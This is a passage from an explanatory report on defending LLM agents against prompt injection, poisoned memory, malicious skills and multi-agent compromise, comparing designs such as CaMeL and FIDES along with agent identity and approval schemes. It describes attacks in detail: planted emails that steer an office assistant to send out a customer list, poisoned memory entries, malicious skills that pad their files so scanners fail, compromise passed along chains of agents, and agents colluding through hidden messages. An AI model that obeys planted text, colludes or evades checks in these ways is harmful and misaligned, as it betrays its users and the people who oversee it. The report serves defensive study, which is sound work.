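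Labels combine by fixed rules. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a text based on both. A text that mixes trusted and untrusted material is labelled untrusted. One policy allows an important action only if trusted data led to it, and another allows a message only if every recipient may read everything in it.

Under these rules, a simple agent that has read one email from a stranger can no longer take important actions, because its whole conversation is now untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted results in variables, which the planner can pass to a tool without reading. A quarantined model can answer questions about the hidden text, and the planner can restrict the form of the answer. For example, the planner can ask whether an email contains a meeting request and accept only yes or no. The attacker may control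 that answer, but one bit is too little to carry an instruction, so a policy can let the planner act on it. The office assistant could sort the morning's mail this way, with a short list of categories as the allowed answers.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when not under attack, and the number of successful attacks left after the researchers removed misjudged cases.

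| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The policy checks reduce successful attacks to zero, and the hidden variables let the agent complete some of the tasks that the checks would otherwise block. Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner, but that planner also has policy checks. Compared with the unprotected agent, average task completion across the four settings falls from 84% to 50%.

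The test also favoured FIDES in one respect, because Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A real company does not know in advance which fields attackers will use, and if it wrongly labels a field as trusted, any text planted there goes straight to the planner.

FIDES's guarantee covers only direct flows of data, so an observer may still learn something from which actions the agent takes. If the assistant emails a warehouse only when a customer's payment is overdue, the warehouse learns from receiving the email that the payment is overdue. Costa and colleagues accept this limit because a stricter rule would forbid most useful work.

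### Simpler patterns, and newer systems

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models. They suggest building narrower agents on one principle: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. Two of their six patterns are the dual LLM and CaMeL's approach of writing a program. The others are simpler:

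- In the action-selector pattern, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results, so text in those results cannot steer it.
- In plan-then-execute, the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything. If the task is to email today's schedule to the boss, a planted calendar entry can alter the email's text, but it cannot add a second email.
- In map-reduce, a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file can lie about itself but cannot affect how the agent reads other files.
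- In context minimisation, the system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer. This protects against a malicious user, such as someone who tries to talk a sales chatbot into a discount.

Some newer systems try to recover the lost usefulness. *SecureClaw* keeps the ordinary step-by-step loop. It completed 59 of AgentDojo's 97 unattacked tasks, twice CaMeL's total in the same comparison, and few attacks succeeded. *CapLite* measured the effect of enforcement unusually directly, by removing the checker that sits outside the model. Without the checker, the share of unattacked tasks completed rose from 25.6% to 31.2%, and 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. The checker therefore accounts for only part of the lost usefulness.

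### Sandboxes and limits on outgoing traffic

A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine or a container, that limits which files, programs and network addresses software can reach. Li and colleagues list sandboxes as one layer of defence for agents, alongside deterministic enforcement for high-consequence actions. They note that some agents that operate a computer already run in a dedicated machine or container with minimal privileges, and that a badly configured sandbox adds risk.

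Sandboxes are most useful for agents that run code or browse the web. Meta gives the example of a research assistant whose browser starts without saved logins, so a malicious page has none to use. The office assistant benefits less because its email and customer-record tools, which are the ones the attacker wants, have to work from inside the sandbox. A sandbox could still stop code in an attachment from reading other files on the computer.

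Limits on outgoing traffic fill part of this gap. The company can approve a list of servers and email addresses, and the network blocks all others. Meta suggests letting a travel assistant visit web addresses that came from a trusted source, but not addresses it has constructed itself. This prevents the agent from leaking stolen text by hiding it in an image's address. Data can still leave through an approved service if the attacker uses it too. If the company allows a file-sharing site, for instance, the assistant could upload the customer list to the attacker's folder there.

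### What formal verification can prove

All these rules depend on software that could have faults. Garby and colleagues found two in CaMeL's tracking. First, CaMeL updates a variable's tags only when the program changes the variable, but leaving it unchanged can also reveal a secret. Second, CaMeL retries after a policy blocks an attempt, but doesn't track the retry loop. Each attempt can reveal one bit about a secret through whether the policy blocks it, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough for a six-digit code, since 2^20 is just over a million. The attacker doesn't write CaMeL's program, so they could probably exploit either fault only if the program already had a suitable structure.

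Formal verification addresses such faults with a mathematical proof, usually checked by a computer, that software has a stated property in every possible run. The proofs cover the software around the model, such as the interpreter and the policy checks, and they hold whatever the model outputs. In Gekker, Steratore and colleagues' *AI Security Priorities* (2026), experts ranked formal verification ninth by importance.

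Garby and colleagues wrote an interpreter for agents in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved a property called noninterference. Take two sets of inputs, d₁ and d₂, that differ only in secret data. For a program that always finishes, and for every public result o:

P(o | d₁) = P(o | d₂)

Someone who sees only the public results therefore learns nothing about the secrets. The property is defined using probabilities because a language model's output is partly random. It also covers tampering if we replace secrets with untrusted data and public results with trusted ones. If a program might never finish, whether it finishes can still reveal something about the secrets.

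Their agent, Randori, uses this interpreter. Of 1,296 attacks on it in the banking tasks, two succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had changed the file. Randori can do such tasks only because its planner is allowed to mark untrusted data as acceptable. This step is called endorsement, and the proof does not cover whether an endorsement is wise.

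Nikolaou and colleagues' *CaMeLoT* instead verifies each plan before any tool runs. It converts CaMeL's program into a map of possible steps and checks every path against rules such as "never send a direct message to an untrusted recipient". If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path and the planner tries to repair the program. The map simplifies loops, so the checker sometimes rejects a safe plan.

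Garby and colleagues' proof depends on the assumption that developers have labelled every source correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool. It also treats outside data sources as part of the program. No theorem here shows that a policy expresses what the company wants, or that the text in an email is true.

### One planted email under each design

Suppose the employee asks for an answer to the delivery question, and the planted text fully controls every model that reads it. Through those models, the attacker tries to send out the customer list and do whatever else the design allows.

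| Design | What it blocks | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| No external communication | Any theft of the customer list, but also the reply to the customer | False or deleted customer records, and a misleading summary for the employee |
| Rule of Two, with approval for emails and record changes | The list, if the employee notices it in the draft | Anything the employee approves without reading |
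| Plan-then-execute | The search for the list, which is not in the plan | False statements in the reply, or another customer's order details |
| CaMeL with policies | The search, and any reply containing data the recipient may not read | False statements in a permitted reply |
| FIDES with policies | Actions that untrusted text has prompted, and messages the recipient may not read | False statements, and hints from which actions the agent takes |
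| Sandbox with approved addresses | Email and web requests to the attacker's own address | Changes to customer records, and theft through an approved service |
| Verified interpreter with policies | The same as CaMeL, without the known tracking faults | False statements, and whatever an endorsement lets through |

### Usefulness, policies and attacks that obey the rules

A company could fairly object that an assistant that finishes a third of its tasks isn't worth having. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters. But the loss in completed tasks depends on the model and the work. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL without policies reduced completion by 21.6 points on average, but by 13.4 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In the FIDES results, completion fell by 16 points on workspace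 tasks, which are the closest to the office assistant's, and by 46 on banking tasks. Some of the loss is also intended. Garby and colleagues quote the developers of TypeGuard, a similar system, who found that many benchmark tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

CaMeL's developers admit that users also have to write the policies and keep them up to date, and may tire of approving exceptions. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, is uneasy about asking ordinary users to do this. Much of the work can apply across settings, though. Costa and colleagues used three generic policies for all four AgentDojo settings, and used an email's sender and recipients to determine who may read it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proposes that an injection should not make an agent release anything beyond what the same task would release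 without the injection. This standard needs no separate release policy and helps researchers judge a defence, but a company still has to label its data, which is probably the larger job.

The attacks that still succeed break none of the designs' rules. Kim and colleagues describe attackers who plant false data, such as the wrong payment details, instead of instructions. If the employee asks the assistant to pay a supplier using the details in an email, and the email is fraudulent, the assistant follows the employee's plan exactly and pays the attacker. Garby and colleagues found similar cases in evaluations of four independent systems, and regard these cases as a limit of tracking information, not a weakness of one design. The designs do confine the attacker to tasks that are already useful to a thief. There are far fewer of those, and the company can protect them individually, for example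 by having the payment tool take bank details only from the supplier's existing record.

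## What should an agent be permitted to do, and who approves it?

A payment tool that takes bank details only from existing records can still pay an invoice that nobody owes, so the company also has to decide who may ask for a payment and on whose behalf. It has barely decided this for the office assistant, which works under the employee's account and may do anything the employee may do. The company could instead give the assistant its own, narrower permissions and have a person approve anything beyond them. These two measures conflict, because an agent with narrower permissions has to ask for approval more often, and people who get many requests stop reading them.

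### Authentication, authorisation and delegation

Authentication establishes who is making a request, usually by checking a credential such as a password or a cryptographic key. Authorisation determines what that person or program may do. In delegation, one party lets another use some of its authority. For example, an employee who wants a colleague to collect a parcel can sign a note that names the colleague and the parcel. The employee could instead lend the colleague their staff badge, but the badge opens every door in the building, and the door records would show the employee entering rather than the colleague.

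The office assistant uses the employee's own account. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of NIST, the US standards agency, describes this kind of credential sharing as a common way to give agents access. The assistant's access is hard to limit because the company's systems check the employee's rights, and the employee's whole job requires far more access than handling one email. The assistant's actions are hard to audit because the records show only the employee. In finance and health care, organisations often need proof of who carried out a transaction, so that nobody can deny it later. An employee who shares an account with an agent can always blame the agent, and the records don't show which of them acted. The company also cannot shut out the assistant without shutting out the employee.

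Developers sometimes instead give an agent an API key, a long string that a program presents to use a service. This can be worse. NIST points out that an API key does not prove who is presenting it, gives broad access to the service, and often sits unprotected in configuration files and logs. Anyone who copies the key can use it until somebody cancels it.

### One task under its own identity

Gekker and colleagues recommend giving an agent a short-lived identity with permissions for one task, instead of its user's full set. This is an application of least privilege, the principle that a person or program should have only the access its present task needs. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system operating it. The office assistant might answer the email about a late delivery like this:

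1. The employee opens the email and asks the assistant to answer it. The company's identity service authenticates the employee and the assistant, which has its own entry in the company's register and a named person responsible for it.
2. The service creates an identity for this task, "the assistant, acting for this employee", which expires after ten minutes.
3. The service issues a token for each system the task needs. A token is a piece of data that a program presents to show what it may do. One token lets the assistant read this email and send one reply to its sender. Another lets it read the orders of the customer with that email address. An existing standard called Rich Authorization Requests can express limits this narrow.
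4. The assistant's scaffolding signs each request with a private key. A thief who copies a token but not the key cannot use the token. A protocol called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession works this way.
5. To find the parcel, the assistant calls a separate tracking agent. The request carries a record of the chain so far, from the employee to the assistant to the tracking agent, and each link can pass on only the authority it received, or less. A specification called Transaction Tokens aims to make this possible.
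6. The planted paragraph tells the assistant to find the customer list. The assistant tries, but it has no token for the file search, so the file system refuses and logs the refusal under the task's identity.
7. The assistant sends its reply, and the service cancels the identity. Someone who noticed the refusal could have cancelled it sooner, and the employee could have gone on working.

The theft fails at step 6 no matter how the model has been manipulated. The log is also much more useful than before, because it shows that an agent answering a delivery question suddenly requested the customer list.

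A system can check some cryptographic tokens, such as macaroons, without contacting a central server, but the company then has trouble revoking them before they expire. Gekker and colleagues think this matters less for agents, which usually work more slowly than the automated calls between small services, so a revocation check before each action would not delay them unacceptably.

The scheme works only when the request is narrow. A request such as "Deal with the morning's mail" could involve invoices, complaints and meeting invitations, and the identity service cannot predict which. The company could issue broad permissions for the whole morning, but that would bring back much of the original problem. Alternatively, it could let the assistant request more access as it works.

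Narrow permissions can also fail because of weaknesses elsewhere in the company. NIST warns that an agent pursuing its goal may exploit a vulnerability or find a forgotten credential that gives it more access. One reader objected in a comment under the post that permissions control what an agent can access, but not what it does with that access. For instance, the agent in Anthropic's example was allowed to read every budget document it used to work out salaries. Rules on data flow, like those in CaMeL and FIDES, address part of this problem.

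### NIST's identity project

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence is planning a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards can work for agents. As a first step, NIST published a concept paper in February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), and asked the public basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should last for one task or stay fixed, and how to issue and revoke its keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a November conference talk.

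The August post, which draws on those responses, mainly argues that agents are reviving old mistakes and that companies can avoid many of them with existing standards. This is harder for consumer services, because a shop's website may be unable to tell a customer from the customer's agent if the agent has the customer's password. Work on separate credentials for such agents is at an early stage. The post announced a sequel on design principles, and the series continued on October 27 with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Between the two posts, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

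In August the project planned to produce more posts, an online resource hub and NIST publications, and Galluzzo's November talk was still about next steps. For now, a company that wants something like the seven steps above has to assemble it from general-purpose standards. Step 5 is the least settled. NIST treats delegation through several agents as an open question, according to WorkOS, which sells login software and advises companies that depend on long chains of agents to "expect to pioneer".

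### How carefully people approve

When an agent needs access it doesn't have, it usually asks its user. Gekker and colleagues expect people to spend more and more time authorising actions they did not initiate, and many to start approving requests without checking them. They regard reviewers' attention as the scarcest resource in the system, and expect companies to bypass any permission scheme that ignores this.

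Their chapter argues this point without measurements, but Anthropic has data from Claude Code, its coding agent. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93%. These figures don't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe and an attentive reviewer might approve just as many.

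A test with dangerous commands is better evidence. According to the website Hyrax, Anthropic found that human testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This confirms that people tire, but even fresh reviewers missed more than four in five dangerous commands, so rest would not have solved the problem. They may have been unable to tell which commands were dangerous, or they may already have been used to clicking "approve".

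Many users stop reviewing individual steps. In an Anthropic study summarised by Resilient Cyber, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), includes Anthropic's caveat that manual approval was the default, so part of the rise may come from users changing the setting to suit a preference they already had.

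The same users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%, according to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki. Experienced users therefore seem to switch to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. Anthropic recommended a similar approach to NIST in March, arguing that if people must approve every action, they might as well do the task themselves. But people have to step in before an action finishes, so this approach suits a long coding job better than an office assistant that can send the customer list in a second.

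People may review plans more carefully than single steps. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, and Hyrax infers that they read plans but click through other approval requests. That is plausible, but users can also reject a plan for being clumsy or missing the point, so the 39% is weak evidence of how many dangerous plans they would catch. NIST similarly mentions "flight plans" that a user approves once before the agent starts. Like CaMeL's programs, such plans are hard to write in advance for a task like handling the morning's mail.

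An attacker can also exploit users' habit of approving requests. Criminals who have stolen a password sometimes send login requests to the owner's phone until the owner taps "approve", and NIST compares an agent that asks for approval too often to this attack. A hijacked office assistant could request approval for twenty harmless actions before a harmful one. It could also ask the employee for a password. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets agents request information from users but warns against using this feature for anything sensitive.

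All the measurements come from one company's coding tool. The office assistant's user might do better than 13.6%, because "send this file to this address?" may be easier for an office worker to judge than a long command is for a programmer. Relying on that user to catch most attacks would still be unwise.

### When one agent reviews another

If people review an agent's actions badly, a second agent could review them instead. Companies already use multi-party authorisation, which requires two people to approve some sensitive actions, such as large payments. It works because the second person knows different things and mostly makes different mistakes. Gekker and colleagues argue that two agents offer weaker assurance than two people. Models trained on similar data probably miss the same problems, and text that fools one may fool the other.

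The size of the effect depends on how closely the mistakes go together. Let m be the chance that each reviewer misses a bad action, and ρ the correlation between their misses, from 0 for unrelated mistakes to 1 for identical ones. The chance that both miss it is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

If each reviewer misses 10% of bad actions and their errors are independent, two reviewers together miss 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they miss 5.5%. With a correlation of 1 they miss 10%, so the second reviewer adds nothing.

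Nobody has measured ρ for the office assistant, but some evidence suggests it would be well above zero. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, attacks that succeeded against the most resistant model often worked on other developers' models too. Those models were acting on the text themselves, and a reviewer that sees only the proposed action might be harder to fool. Still, buying the second agent from a different company would not make its mistakes independent of the first agent's.

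Anthropic's test seems to support the opposite conclusion. Auto mode's classifier is one model checking another. Hyrax reports that it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its performance did not decline over a session. Anthropic concluded that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. In August it made auto mode the default on several plans, though customers on the Enterprise plan still have to switch it on.

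The two findings are compatible. Two people are better than two agents if the people are attentive, and the people in Anthropic's test mostly were not. Choosing reviewers who make unrelated mistakes helps little when one of them catches few of the commands. Even with completely unrelated mistakes, two such testers would together have caught only about 25% of the commands, and adding one tester to the classifier would have cut the share of missed commands from 11% to about 9.5%.

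An agent's review is therefore a good replacement for routine approval clicks by people, but a poor last barrier against a skilled attacker. Anthropic tested the classifier on a set of commands, and Nasr and colleagues found that classifiers do much worse against attackers who adapt to them. Anthropic also sells the product that the test favours. For actions that could do serious harm, Gekker and colleagues would rely on human review, limits enforced by hardware, or formal verification. Because people review poorly by the fiftieth request, human review belongs on that list only if requests are rare and easy to understand.

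### Summaries that a reviewer can check

The employee needs a summary to review a request quickly. The model is the obvious choice to write it, but an attacker may control the model. Gekker and colleagues propose research on interfaces that start with a short summary, highlight the riskiest parts and let the reviewer open the details. They also suggest "commitment mechanisms" that let a reviewer verify the summary against the raw data.

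Such a mechanism could use a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes if the file is altered. When the assistant asks to send an email, software outside the model would record hashes of the draft, the attachments and the messages the assistant had read. Each statement in the summary would link to its source, and the hash would confirm that the reviewer was seeing the same material the assistant had used. If the summary described an attached customer list as a delivery schedule, the reviewer could open the attachment and see the error.

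This method fails if the employee does not open the file, which the approval data suggest will be common. It also fails when the summary leaves something out, because an employee who checks each statement will still find it true. A hash proves that a file is unchanged, but it cannot show that the summary mentions everything important. If the assistant has read three hundred files, nobody will search them for what was left out. The method also cannot detect a fraudulent invoice, because the summary accurately repeats the invoice's false information.

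Some of these failures are avoidable if ordinary software writes the most important lines. Without asking the model, a program can look up the recipient's address, the number of customer records in an attachment and whether the company has written to that address before.

### Acting first and asking later

Gekker and colleagues also propose letting an agent take tentative actions before a reviewer approves them, with a way to undo any that are rejected. They call this speculative execution, a term borrowed from computer processors, which can start work before it is clear whether the result will be needed. It would help with long tasks, which become impractically slow if the agent has to stop for approval at every sensitive step.

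The office assistant could update ten customer records during the morning while the database kept the old versions. At noon the employee would review all ten changes together and reject one, and the database would restore that record. The employee would be interrupted once instead of ten times and could see how the changes fitted together.

The method fails when an action has effects outside the system that can undo it. Nobody can recall an email once the recipient has read it. The company can hold outgoing mail for an hour, but that is the same as making the email wait for approval. Database changes can also have outside effects. If the assistant changes a delivery address at nine and the warehouse ships the order at ten, restoring the old address at noon does not bring the parcel back.

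If an agent has taken a long chain of actions, say twenty steps, and the reviewer rejects the third, the system may have to undo the seventeen that followed, including some that were good. Gekker and colleagues list this among the open design problems, along with deciding which actions are reversible and how to present a chain to the reviewer. Reviewers may also become reluctant to reject a step, since doing so can destroy finished work.

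### Dividing up the office assistant's work

These methods suit different actions. For the office assistant, a reasonable division would reserve the employee's attention for the few requests that could do lasting harm:

| Action | Standing permission | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Read the email it is answering | Yes, for this task | Nobody beyond the employee's original request |
| Reply to a known customer about that customer's own order | One reply | A classifier |
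| Correct a customer's phone number | That record only, with the old version kept | The employee, afterwards |
| Change a delivery address | None | The employee, before the change |
| Email a file to a new address | None | The employee, who sees the recipient and file contents as ordinary software reports them |
| Change a supplier's bank details | None | A person in finance, who first calls the supplier on a number already on record |
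| Export the customer list | None | Nobody, because staff do this without the assistant |

Someone has to write these rules and revise them whenever the assistant gets a new tool. Gekker and colleagues recommend keeping every version of the policy so that an investigator can later determine which rules applied when the assistant acted.

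## What protects an agent from poisoned memory, third-party tools and other agents?

Some of what the office assistant reads or installs during a task remains after the task ends and its permissions expire. A false note can stay in its memory for weeks, and a malicious add-on can act every time the assistant uses it. If the assistant works with other agents, they may act on a fraudulent message before anyone notices it. Researchers have tested defences for memory fairly directly. Criminals have already used malicious add-ons on a large scale, but there is very little evidence on how well defences against these add-ons work.

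### How a planted memory does harm later

When an agent with long-term memory reads a document, its model decides what to save. When a user later makes a request, the scaffolding looks up entries on that topic and adds them to the model's input. If the agent has saved a supplier's false bank details from an email, the note it finds weeks later is in its own words. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, points out that such a summary hides the information's untrusted origin, so a check of the note's text finds nothing wrong.

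Many early attack demonstrations were unrealistic. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) objects that the attackers often needed direct access to the memory store or the agent. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) assumes only that the attacker can write some of the documents the agent reads. It tested six current models as back-office assistants, each through 60 simulated sessions repeated five times, with 150 planted items. Some items were standing instructions to copy material to an outside address, and others were false values, such as a supplier's account. A request involving the same topic followed each item 1 to 40 sessions later.

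The test compared a plain memory with two versions that used provenance labels, which record where an entry came from. Software marked the user's statements as trusted and anything the model wrote after reading an outside document as untrusted. In one version, the model saw the labels but could ignore them. In the other, software enforced the labels by preventing an untrusted entry from starting an action until the user confirmed it. A confirmed value then counted as the user's own statement. The table shows the share of planted items that later caused a wrong action. It also shows the share of ordinary requests that, with no attack under way, each model completed correctly without involving the user.

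| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, labels shown | Attack success, labels enforced | Ordinary work, no defence | Ordinary work, labels shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% |
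| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% |

Most of the variation in the first column arose when the models read the documents. The five models other than Llama saved something from 12% of the planted documents that bluntly told the agent to ignore earlier settings, but from 53% of the plainly worded ones. A plain false statement is harder to reject because it looks like a genuine notice from a supplier.

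Labels alone worked well for some models and badly for others, even among models from the same developer. When only untrusted entries were available for an action, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never used them, but Llama used them in 347 of 349 cases. An update could also change how a model treats labels, so enforcement is safer.

Enforcement still depends on the user. All the remaining successful attacks against Llama came from prompts that the simulated user approved. This user approved one bad value in ten, and raising that rate to one in two increased the attack success rate to 15%. Real users may be even less careful, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

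With enforcement, every model completed 86% of ordinary requests without involving the user. Each legitimate fact from outside, such as a supplier's real new account, required one question or confirmation the first time an action needed it. The number of interruptions therefore grows with the number of such facts, not the number of requests, which seems reasonable for checking bank details. Labels without enforcement were more annoying with cautious models, which asked again because the memory system had merged the user's answers with untrusted entries. About half of Gemini's questions were about something the user had already told it.

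### Expiry, rollback and entries that should be dead

In Motwani's labelled versions, untrusted entries expired after 20 sessions. Expiry limits how long a planted entry stays in memory, but it does not stop an attack that comes before then, and it also deletes accurate entries. With enforcement on, Sonnet, Gemini and Llama could not find a needed detail in 1% to 4% of ordinary requests, compared with none when there was no defence.

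Rollback is meant to remove everything that came from a bad source once somebody has identified it. Without source labels, 67% to 93% of the saved planted items survived rollback, because the agent's notes did not record where they came from. None survived when the notes were labelled. Motwani did not measure how much legitimate memory was also removed, but the labels covered whole sessions, so a true fact noted in the same session as a planted email would have been removed too.

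A company also has to check that its memory system stops returning entries once they are retracted. Many systems mark an outdated entry as invalid but keep it for the record. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five memory systems, each loaded with a revoked policy and its replacement. In one scenario, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release. Graphiti returned the revoked policy by default, and mem0 did so with one retrieval setting changed. Both ranked it above its replacement every time, and agents then took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials.

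A filter that removed revoked entries before the model saw them reduced this to zero. Telling the model to disregard superseded facts reduced it only to 37.2%, because nothing in the retrieved text showed which policy was superseded. Checking where an entry came from would not have helped, since the old policy did come from the company.

These figures don't measure how well the defences would work against an attacker who studies them. Motwani's planted texts were simple and fixed. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that checking entries one at a time as the agent writes them misses those that do harm only in combination or after a later trigger. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning. Rewording a planted note would not get it past an enforced label, but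 the attacker can still fool the person who answers the prompt. For example, an employee who checks a supplier's account against the same fraudulent email will confirm it.

### Malicious skills

A skill is a package of plain-language instructions, often with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a task. Users of OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers, can get skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. In February 2026 the security company Koi (2026) reported 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, or about 12%. According to The Hacker News (2026), 335 of them told users to first install other software that was actually Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs. By February 16 the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones.

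Other counts are much lower. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started from 98,380 skills and, by observing their behaviour, confirmed 157 as malicious, less than 0.2%. Results from the marketplaces' own scanners also vary widely. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that they flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory, and that such high shares may include many false alarms. One actor was behind 54.1% of the malicious activity in the 98,380-skill snapshot, so the share of malicious skills is a poor guide to the chance that a typical user installs one.

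ClawHub responded by scanning skills and blocking those that the scanners flagged. Between February and May, Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that the marketplace had not blocked. One had 22 megabytes of padding after the malicious command, which made the file too large for many scanners to process. Another, called money-radar, recommended financial products from a list it fetched from the publisher's server each time it ran, so the publisher could change the recommendations without changing the installed skill. OpenClaw deleted all five after the report, and marketplaces had also removed all 157 skills in the earlier study. Removing a skill prevents new installations from the marketplace but comes too late for anyone who has already installed it.

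### Bills of materials, signatures and versions

Software companies often publish a bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, proposes a mandatory equivalent for agents. It would list the model, scaffolding, tools, outside services and third-party agents, with the origin, version and known vulnerabilities of each. A company with such a list could quickly check whether any of its agents used one of the 824 skills. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) releases a machine-readable format for these lists.

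Signing protects a package from tampering between its publisher and its user. The publisher signs a hash of the package with a private key, and the installer checks the signature before accepting the package. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) compares this to the way phones check apps. With version tracking, the company approves one exact version and reviews any update before installing it. These checks can catch an altered package, but a criminal can sign malware too. A signature on money-radar would have stayed valid no matter what the publisher's server sent.

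A signed skill may behave differently after the provider updates the model, even if none of the skill's files has changed, because its instructions are in plain language and their effect depends on the model. A company that rents a model usually cannot compute a hash of it and has to rely on the provider's version name. The bill of materials should therefore record the exact model version and the tests the agent passed with it. In a comment to NIST for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, Siskind, Shea and Chernin (2026) call on US agencies to demand a bill of materials from AI vendors and to repeat security tests after significant model updates.

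None of this shows that the measures prevent attacks. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, found no direct evidence that supply-chain defences prevent attacks, although the review reached the same verdict on six of its seven groups of defences. Defences against poisoned stored files, such as models and packages, are more developed than defences for services an agent depends on while it runs. Siddik found no dedicated benchmark for flaws like the one in a package proxy that gave OpenAI's agents internet access before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Limits on outgoing traffic would probably help more than a signature against a skill like money-radar.

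### How compromise passes along a chain

Suppose the company divides the office assistant's work among three agents, so that none of them can read strangers' email, open private files and send messages. The customer list can still leak:

1. The first agent reads the planted email and writes a summary, which includes the request to send the customer list for verification.
2. The second agent may search files but never reads email. It receives the summary from a colleague it trusts and fetches the list.
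3. The third agent may send messages. It receives a file and an address from the second agent, and sends the file.

Each agent did something it was allowed to do, at the request of an agent it was supposed to obey. The violation becomes clear only when someone traces the request back through the whole chain. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works, reports experiments with this pattern, called control-flow hijacking. Planted text can also spread through shared memory and may remain there after the company has shut down the agent that first read it.

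The natural defence is to attach a record of origin to everything agents pass to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a modified CaMeL that sends instructions and data between agents separately, and it stopped every attack in their test. But the test used a fixed set of attacks on a fixed group of agents, so it does not show what would happen if an outside company's agent joined the chain. Credentials that can only lose authority as agents pass them on would also limit the damage from an attack.

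### Why certifying each agent is not enough

Schroeder de Witt (2025) argues in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that groups of agents can behave in ways that nobody could predict by studying each agent alone. Examples include secret collusion through messages hidden in ordinary text, and failures that cascade from one agent to the next. Mallah applies this to regulation, arguing that a scheme that certifies components separately will also certify systems whose agents each comply with the rules but cause harm together.

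A certificate for one agent covers only the inputs that testers tried and the harms they looked for. In a group, other agents supply many of the inputs, and harm may appear only when their outputs are combined. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment that tested fragments of a malicious prompt separately and together, and found that the harm came from combining them. Agents can also jointly reveal a secret even when each discloses only facts it is allowed to.

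Having the agents vote does not necessarily help. Classical methods for reaching agreement among unreliable computers require fewer than a third of them to be faulty, so a group of seven can tolerate two. That works if failures are mostly independent, but seven agents that run on the same model may all be misled by the same planted text and fail at once.

It is much less clear how often interaction between agents makes things worse. When a group of agents fails, a single agent might have failed in the same way. Yang and colleagues found 21 evaluations that could have settled this by comparing the group with a single agent, but only six did so. They also counted 36 evaluations, some of them among the 21, of effects that have no single-agent equivalent. Of these 36, 12 varied the relationship between the agents to see whether it mattered. Mallah cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents,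 where agents invented a religion and created malware, but there was no comparison to show how much their interaction contributed. Interaction can also reduce risk, for instance if one agent leaves a planted request out of the summary it passes to another.

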